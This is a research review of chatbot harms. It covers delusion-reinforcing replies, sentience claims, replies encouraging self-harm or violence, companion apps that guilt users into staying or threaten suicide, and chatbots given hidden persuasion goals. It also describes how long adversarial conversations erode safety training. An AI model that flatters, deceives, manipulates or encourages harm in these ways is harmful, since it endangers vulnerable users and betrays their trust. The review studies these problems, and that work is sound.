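To measure such behaviour, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing suicidal thoughts. Because labelling every message by hand was not feasible, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model score how well a code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about self-harm, violence and a few other things.

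The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between Gemini and the majority of them. Gemini's labels were much more reliable for some codes than for others. People confirmed 13 of the 14 checked messages that Gemini had labelled as a chatbot claiming sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had labelled as a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas.

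Averaged across users, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and did so in all but one of the logs. They endorsed a delusion in 29.4 per cent of their messages, while users expressed one in 15.5 per cent of theirs. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages (above 80 per cent in one passage of the paper). This probably overstates the flattery, because it includes the unreliable code for grand significance and another for summarising what the user said, which a good listener also does.

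Chatbots were 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. The rest of the conversation also tended to be over 50 per cent longer after such a claim. The claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have prompted them.

The researchers checked by hand every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent. In 9.9 per cent they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 per cent. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed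 his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and then taking revenge. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

These percentages are based on very few people. Only three users sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. Gemini alone labelled most of the chatbots' replies, and when people checked ten that it had flagged as encouraging violence, they agreed with only three of the flags. Those ten came from the whole collection, and flags may be more accurate right after a real threat, but the reported one-in-three rate of encouraging violence could still be too high. One sentence in the paper gives 17 per cent instead, which appears to be the rate of discouragement. Even the lower figure would be alarming in a product that people turn to in a crisis.

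### Why a long history changes the replies

Before each reply, the software feeds the model the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so in a long chat it no longer received the earliest messages. Some models now accept more than a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models adapt to patterns in this text, which researchers call in-context learning, so a chatbot can pick up a user's tone or preferred format without further training. For the same reason, a chatbot that has treated a delusion as true in many replies is more likely to do so in the next one.

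People who attack chatbots already exploit this by filling the context with examples of forbidden behaviour, or by escalating in small steps, until the model stops following its safety training. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open models replied safely 85 to 100 per cent of the time at the first turn, but as little as 15 per cent after long, persistent pressure. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a deluded user may weaken the same safeguards without meaning to.

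To test this, one researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence that the world is a simulation. The researchers then sent the same worrying messages to five models after giving them none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, with the chatbot's replies presented as the model's own.

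GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall, and their replies tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly when they had more history. They often drew on their relationship with Lee and took responsibility for earlier mistakes, so that the change of course would not feel like a betrayal. The test used only one invented conversation, but it shows that a long history need not weaken a model's safeguards.

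A user's delusion can weaken a chatbot's response to their distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared matched conversations in which the user's distress grew, with and without a delusion. Models differed little when the user was only distressed. When the same distress was part of a delusional story, some smaller open models largely stopped intervening. They still sounded empathetic, but no longer separated sympathy for the person's pain from agreement with the belief.

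### Replaying real conversations to newer models

Invented users may behave differently from real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 real users in the collection described above. At each user message, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 judged for 16 behaviours. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript, so that every model responded to the same messages.

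In the original chats, the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2 per cent of the time. This category covers endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, overstating abilities and talk of awakening or emergence. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 15.6 per cent. Part of that fall arises because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original replies were bad, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, scored only 50.3 per cent when they ran it again. On equal terms, the two models therefore differ by 34.7 percentage points, about half of the apparent improvement.

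The size of the improvement varies by company. The figures below are percentages of replies. Each row uses stretches of conversation chosen because the original chatbot had shown that row's behaviour in them.

| Behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
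| Claimed or implied sentience | 81.1 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Discouraged self-harm | 28.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion outright, and most of its remaining score comes from mystical talk about awakening and consciousness. But progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3 per cent of replies. Most of the models in the table already have successors, and a new version could do better or worse.

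Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. Given only a short stretch of conversation, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. With 350 earlier messages added, it failed in 41.1 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure comes only from conversations with that many earlier messages. Some of the failures may also be harmless, since a later reply need not repeat a warning.

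The researchers also estimated the effect of conversation length, controlling for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate at which chatbots professed love, friendship or a unique bond by about 6 percentage points and the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 points. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or encouraging harm.

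The drop in discouraging harm seems to conflict with the result for GPT-5.2 Instant, which became more protective as Lee's history grew. The results may differ because the added turns made Lee's delusion more obvious. In the replayed chats, the last 20 messages stayed the same, and the added messages were whatever the user and chatbot had discussed before. A long history may help a model that can recognise a pattern in it, but hinder the same model when the warning signs are scattered among hundreds of other messages.

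### Recognising a crisis that builds slowly

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) examined when models detect a crisis and how they then respond. They sent 15 models the same script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The fictional user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moves from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas that involve the AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated every reply.

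On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 began to describe the situation in clinical terms and advised the user to step away from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant settled on a clinical view by day 21 but never gave that advice, and instead offered itself as a source of support. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, engaged with the user's ideas for the whole month without treating them as possible signs of illness. Their replies became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, which could easily be mistaken for good care.

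Recognizing possible illness early also has drawbacks. Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature because the user had so far described only mild experiences. Someone told on the third day that they may be ill could switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The study ran each model once and kept to the same script whatever the model replied, so it cannot show whether early or late advice would have helped a real person more.

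Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different points in a conversation. They held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, using another language model as the user. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then faded, even as the user persisted. GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end, when the user was more likely to need them.

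Kirgis and colleagues also found that results depended on how they accessed the model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface that most researchers use as it did in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the interface. The tests with Lee's history used a programming interface, so their exact rates may not match what users experience.

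Safeguards that check one message at a time are poorly suited to this problem, because each reply in an escalating conversation may look acceptable by itself. *AI Psychosis* (2026) recommends monitoring the direction of the whole conversation. A company could look for a user who writes later each night, mentions friends less and grows more certain of a special mission. It would have to watch private conversations closely, and it would sometimes flag novelists and religious believers by mistake.

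### Memory between conversations

Closing a chat used to erase it, but several chatbots now have persistent memory, which stores personal details and supplies them to the model in later conversations. Nicholls and colleagues argue that this continuity and larger context windows were necessary for AI-associated delusions to take their present form. A chatbot with memory can continue discussing a user's discovery from the previous week, whereas one without it would need the user to explain the discovery again.

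There is little evidence on the effect of memory itself. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which excluded earlier conversations, so they could only suggest that memory adds to the risk. *DelusionEval* did not test memory systems either. Moore and colleagues say GPT-4o may have behaved better in the replay than in the original chats because of differences in memory, standing instructions or model version. If so, their test may underestimate how often some chatbots reinforce delusions in actual use.

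Memory might also protect people. A model with a record that a user was sleeping well and seeing friends a month ago has a better chance of detecting a decline than one with no record of them. Whether memory helps or harms probably depends on what the system stores. A note that the user "has discovered a new branch of mathematics" would carry the delusion into every new chat. If the system instead recorded that the user had stopped sleeping, that could prompt concern.

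Turning memory off would not necessarily break a spiral, because users can carry material from one conversation to another themselves. In the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues found people who devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. One user asked the chatbot to write a text that would maintain its personality despite the safeguards, then repeatedly revised the text and pasted it into new conversations. The chatbot told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

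## How companion chatbots create attachment and discourage leaving

Users who paste a saved personality into each new chat are attached to one particular character, and companion apps sell such characters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that the apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more the longer people use the app. Many users want such a bond and find it comforting, but the features that comfort them can also make a companion hard to leave.

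### Persona and declared affection

Many companion apps let users choose a character's background, avatar and voice. These details give people someone to picture and help the company sell the product. Replika promises "a companion that truly cares", while Kindroid and xAI give their default characters glamorous, sexualised looks. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) warn in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* that such looks may draw users into longer sessions or purchases. Their report comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group.

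In 2025 a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died on his way to meet a woman who existed only as a Meta chatbot persona. Joshi and colleagues, citing a Reuters investigation, recount that the chatbot had repeatedly assured him that she was real and had invited him to "her apartment", giving an address. Many users of romantic personas know they are fictional, but someone whose memory or judgement is failing may lose track of this, and a chatbot that claims to be real can then put them in danger. A rule that personas must never claim to be real people would help in such cases and take little away from users who knowingly enjoy the fiction.

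Companions also express affection for users, and sometimes claim to need them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care, begged for love or started sexual exchanges that the user did not want. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Users who believe that a companion needs them may feel that leaving is cruel, and if they stay, the company keeps a customer. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that companions can behave this way but doesn't establish how often they do.

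Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effect of chatbot warmth in a randomised trial. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and others colder. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experience. On 100-point scales, people who talked to them felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put people off. A company that tuned its chatbot for attachment might therefore end up with one that nobody found excessively warm.

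### Memory, availability and unprompted messages

A companion that remembers a sister's name or last week's argument seems to know the user. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) lists enhanced memory among the extras that Replika and Kindroid sell, along with unlimited messaging and sexual content. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Four weeks of short chats may have been too little for memory to matter. Memory may also discourage people from leaving without improving the conversation, because a user who leaves after two years loses the shared history.

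Companion chatbots are available at any hour and don't ask for support in return unless the company designs them to. This helps people who are alone in the middle of the night. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), constant availability can relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, but heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already have little support. The company also benefits from this availability, because people can turn to its product whenever they feel low.

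Some apps also give users reasons to return. Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. Once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, companions on Nika AI write a journal entry about it and describe their feelings. There is little direct evidence of how users are affected when a companion messages them first, but dating apps offer a precedent. Chen and Hiniker note that Match Group used notices such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, and became subject to a permanent US Federal Trade Commission order restricting its deceptive advertising.

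### Paying for closeness

Once a user is attached, a company can charge for the next step in the relationship. The chatbot Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" and, when the user could not open them, replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together." The reply presented the purchase as something the couple might do together, rather than as a way to get a feature, as an ordinary upgrade notice would.

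*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that every app it examined used an in-app currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Four, including Replika and Linky, lacked clear information about how to unsubscribe.

*Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) studied Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, and found that interruptions from moderation and payment prompts broke their trust in the companion and the platform. It recommends keeping sales prompts out of conversations about self-harm, grief, trauma or family crises, but acknowledges that this may conflict with Soul's business model, which depends on selling "emotional value".

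### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The software can use a goodbye to detect that the user is about to leave, while there is still time to reply.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps to see how companies use that moment. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

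Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but one app is not enough to tell whether its purpose, business model or instructions to the model made the difference. Revenue alone does not explain the differences between apps, since Chai and Talkie both carried advertising and Talkie's rate was four times Chai's. Users also create many of the characters on Character.AI, so the company may not have written the ones that discourage leaving.

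The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They asked 1,161 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then send a goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
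|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to be hurt or abandoned | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

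The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. They are shares of the manipulative replies only, so claims of hurt or abandonment made up about 8 per cent of all replies from the five apps.

The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People stayed because they were curious, while the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why anyone stayed. Among those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

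De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the absolute effect was small. People who received a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages, and even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half. The participants were paid and had only just started using the chatbot. Someone who has been attached to a chatbot for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the tactic.

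In a final experiment, people read the replies and judged a fictional company that used them. When the chatbot claimed to be hurt or tried to restrain the user, people were more likely to say that they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hint did no worse than a neutral farewell on either measure, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that tracked only cancellations and complaints might therefore drop the clingiest replies but keep the hint, which was the most effective reply.

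### Dark patterns beyond companion apps

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users into choices they did not intend, such as staying, paying or disclosing. Joshi and colleagues reviewed earlier research on websites, games and other technologies and identified 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. These involve data collection, misleading information, prolonged use, false emotional connection and pressure to pay. In one crude example, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, a companion app called Cute AI asks departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". An example that is easier to overlook is ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, which puts "keep chatting" on a large black button and the exit option, "This was helpful", in small text.

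The CDT list describes and illustrates possible patterns but does not measure how common each one is. For instance, Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies time advertisements to moments when a user is vulnerable. They include patterns that nobody designed, because a language model can produce guilt-inducing text without being told to. They also note that products differ, which suggests that companies' choices matter even when the model writes the words.

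*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Three of the 14 models also judged all the replies. One category, user retention, covers attempts to build a friendship with the user, especially ones that misrepresent what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77 per cent of the conversations testing for it, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. Because the prompts invited this behaviour, the rates indicate how readily the models produce it when prompted, not how often ordinary users encounter it.

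All of those models date from 2024 or earlier and have successors. A somewhat newer comparison by Kirk and colleagues covers 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 rated each model's relationship-seeking behavior towards the user on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by about one point a year. So general assistants have become more like companions, and many people already use them that way. A third of the UK adults in the trial had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

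### Loneliness and dependence in trials

Trials of whether chatbots reduce loneliness seem to contradict each other. In an earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues, people who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week became less lonely, mainly because they felt heard. Longer trials have found much less benefit.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

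The random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effects of design. At equal amounts of use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, although these advantages shrank with heavy use. A more human-sounding product therefore does not always create more dependence. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones.

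Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a bad month, may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. The subtitle of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) states a similar link, that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, but this does not establish what causes what either.

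Differences in duration probably explain part of the disagreement, since novelty could account for the result of a one-week study. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People also felt less understood each week. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

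A trial's results also depend on its comparison group. A trial that compares people only with their earlier selves cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of other events in their lives. If the comparison group does nothing, an apparent benefit of the companion may come from having any pleasant daily task. If both groups talk to chatbots, the trial cannot detect benefits or harms that the two chatbots share. Kirk and colleagues partly avoided these problems by comparing daily users with people who had a single conversation in the month. Another trial assigned 183 people to a companion or to word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming, which is evidence against calling companions inherently addictive.

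All of this is weak evidence about the people clinicians and families worry about most. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Someone who spends whole evenings with an AI partner may respond quite differently, and researchers could not ethically assign anyone to that much use.

### How agreement affects human relationships

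A chatbot could also change how people feel about the friends they still see. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, and the study measured only expectations, not actual conversations with those people.

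In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of a neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people, but they said they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The effects on advice-seeking were no stronger in people with weaker social networks, which suggests the influence is not confined to isolated users.

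Offering users a choice of styles may not help. When another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

### Teenagers

Estimates of teenagers' chatbot use depend on what kind of use is measured. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of US teenagers use AI companions, while Ibrahim and colleagues cite a figure of 12 per cent for teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support. A teenager who tried out a character for fun would probably count only towards the higher figure.

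The experiments described above studied adults, so their results may not apply to teenagers, whose families have brought several of the lawsuits against Character.AI. The effects on teenagers may be stronger. Chen and Hiniker note that some young adults already compare their human partners with an AI companion. A 14-year-old who has never dated has less to compare a companion with, and could learn from it that a partner is always available and that leaving is cruel. However, in an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that older participants ended their trial slightly more dependent on the chatbot than younger ones.

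### Grief when a companion changes

When users are attached to a harmful chatbot, repairing it can distress them. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users reported grief-like reactions, and 404 Media describes some as having mental health crises. Character.AI users later complained that changes to the platform had "lobotomized" their companions. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called the loss "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

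GPT-4o also endorsed delusions far more often than its successor when researchers replayed real conversations. Retiring it probably protected some users and hurt others, and both groups may include isolated people. The distress of those it hurt does little to justify keeping a dangerous model, but it does give companies good reason to give notice, explain the change, and test future models for attachment before release, while no users depend on them.

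Companies could also profit from users' grief. Joshi and colleagues warn that a company could charge attached users to keep a retired model, or threaten to erase a companion's memories unless the user upgraded. They had not yet seen a chatbot company do either.

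## How chatbots can steer users for someone else's benefit

A chatbot that learns to flatter people can harm them without anyone intending it. In other cases, the company that runs the chatbot (its operator), an advertiser or a fraudster wants something from the user and can give the chatbot a goal that the user cannot see. The simplest way is to write the goal into the system prompt. A man who asks a bank's chatbot where to put his savings cannot tell whether its instructions favour the fund with the highest fees.

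A hidden goal makes it easier to say who is responsible, because the person who wrote the chatbot's instructions can intend harm, while philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can intend anything. The two kinds of harm overlap, however. When a companion app sends messages begging a user to stay, its maker may have instructed it to, or the model may have learned to do so from its training data.

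### The Google DeepMind experiments

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments on how well a model can pursue a hidden goal. The experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

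Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more in one of three ways:

- **Cards.** They read information cards that favoured one side.
- **Goal only.** They talked to a chatbot with a secret goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent facts. The researchers call this non-explicit steering.
- **Told to manipulate.** They talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The researchers call this explicit steering.

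Afterwards, the researchers checked whether each person's view had switched to the promoted side or, if it already leaned that way, had moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They also asked participants to take a free step, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and to give up part of their bonus payment by donating it to a campaign, investing it in their chosen fund or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement.

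The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome after talking to the chatbot divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. An asterisk means the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Policy, goal only | Policy, told to manipulate | Finance, goal only | Finance, told to manipulate | Health, goal only | Health, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
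| View strengthened | 1.39* | 1.46* | 3.53* | 4.76* | 0.73* | 1.04 |
| View flipped | 1.83* | 2.10* | 3.05* | 3.44* | 0.79 | 1.42* |
| Took a free step | 1.25* | 1.34* | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Gave up money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.52* | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Opinions changed more than behaviour. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35 per cent switched after reading the cards, compared with 62 per cent after talking to the goal-only chatbot and 65 per cent after talking to the one told to manipulate. The share who invested bonus money was 52 per cent with the cards, 60 per cent with the goal-only chatbot and 62 per cent with the one told to manipulate. Donations to policy campaigns rose from 12 to 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

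The ratios for finance are high partly because the cards had little effect there. The chatbot told to manipulate was least effective in finance, where it strengthened the views of 49 per cent of the people who could show this outcome, compared with 56 per cent in policy and 59 per cent in health. But the cards strengthened the views of only 17 per cent in finance, compared with 47 per cent in policy and 58 per cent in health. The health cards were reviews by other users, which people may find more convincing than analysts' opinions. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training on medical topics.

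Results varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to take the free step and to give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy views and to donate. These comparisons combine the chatbot groups with the people who read cards, so they do not isolate the chatbot's effect in each country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and pay whatever the source of the argument.

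### Why manipulative cues did not predict success

In the policy experiments, a language model checked every chatbot reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent from the chatbot given only a goal. Yet the two flipped nearly the same share of opinions, 49 and 46 per cent. Across all three topics, the two chatbots differed significantly in only three of 12 comparisons.

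One reason may be that some of these tactics put people off. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change someone's mind, while those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Ordinary arguments probably changed many minds too, since the study counts any change of mind, however the chatbot achieved it. Cues are also hard to count. The model that checked for them was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but on harder ones it matched human judgements only 57 per cent of the time.

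A developer who only counts manipulative cues before release could therefore approve a model that seldom manipulates people but is effective when it does. Removing appeals to fear and guilt would lower the count but might leave the tactics that work. A developer who only measures changes of mind would miss failed attempts to manipulate and could mistake good arguments for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring both, in the subjects and countries where people will use the model. This costs much more than an automated test because it needs thousands of participants. The goal-only results also suggest that a business that gives its chatbot a sales target and forbids deception may still get some manipulation.

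### Messages tailored to the person

Advertisers and campaigners have long hoped to persuade people by matching messages to their personalities. Language models make this easier because they can write a different message for each person. Akbulut and colleagues review two studies with different findings on how much this helps. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in large experiments on political persuasion, found that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual information in a reply mattered more. The two teams defined and carried out personalisation differently, which may partly explain the different results.

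*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested advertisements written for people high in openness or neuroticism. Among 400 participants, 51.1 per cent preferred the AI's version and 48.9 per cent the human expert's, effectively a tie. This suggests that a model can replace the expert, but it does not show that tailoring works, because both advertisements were tailored. In a second study of 800 people, the AI's advertisements used general appeals, such as authority and scarcity, and were preferred 59.1 per cent of the time.

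There is little direct evidence on whether chatbots sway vulnerable people more than others. Akbulut and colleagues did not test this and list it as future work. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot affected advice-seeking no more strongly in people with weak social networks. Small average effects are only partly reassuring, since a tactic that barely affects most people could still affect a few strongly. A personality score is also a cruder guide to a person than what they tell a chatbot about their debts, illnesses and bereavements.

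### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. It also promised not to sell users' data to advertisers or show ads to anyone it predicted was under 18. By the end of August, the platform had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google extended the ads in its AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations. Fortune's *openai to begin putting ads in chatgpt* (2026) reported in January 2026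 that Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

In the first American test, OpenAI matched ads to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a narrower arrangement in August, which used the current topic, general location and type of device, and used other ChatGPT activity only if the user opted in. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

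OpenAI at first kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to its rules between March and August. Search Engine Journal reports that the permitted categories now include supplements, medical testing and health insurance, and that OpenAI has left its original statement about sensitive topics in place. OpenAI reconciles the two on its help page by allowing approved health companies to advertise, but not next to personal health conversations. That boundary is hard to draw in practice, because someone who asks which supplement might help them sleep is shopping but may also be describing an illness.

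Outside researchers have started to check which ads ChatGPT users see. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Accounts representing people in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2 per cent for each extra $1,000 of median household income, so a difference of $20,000 would lower them by about a third. The researchers could not determine why, but the cause may be advertisers' choices or what the simulated users talked about.

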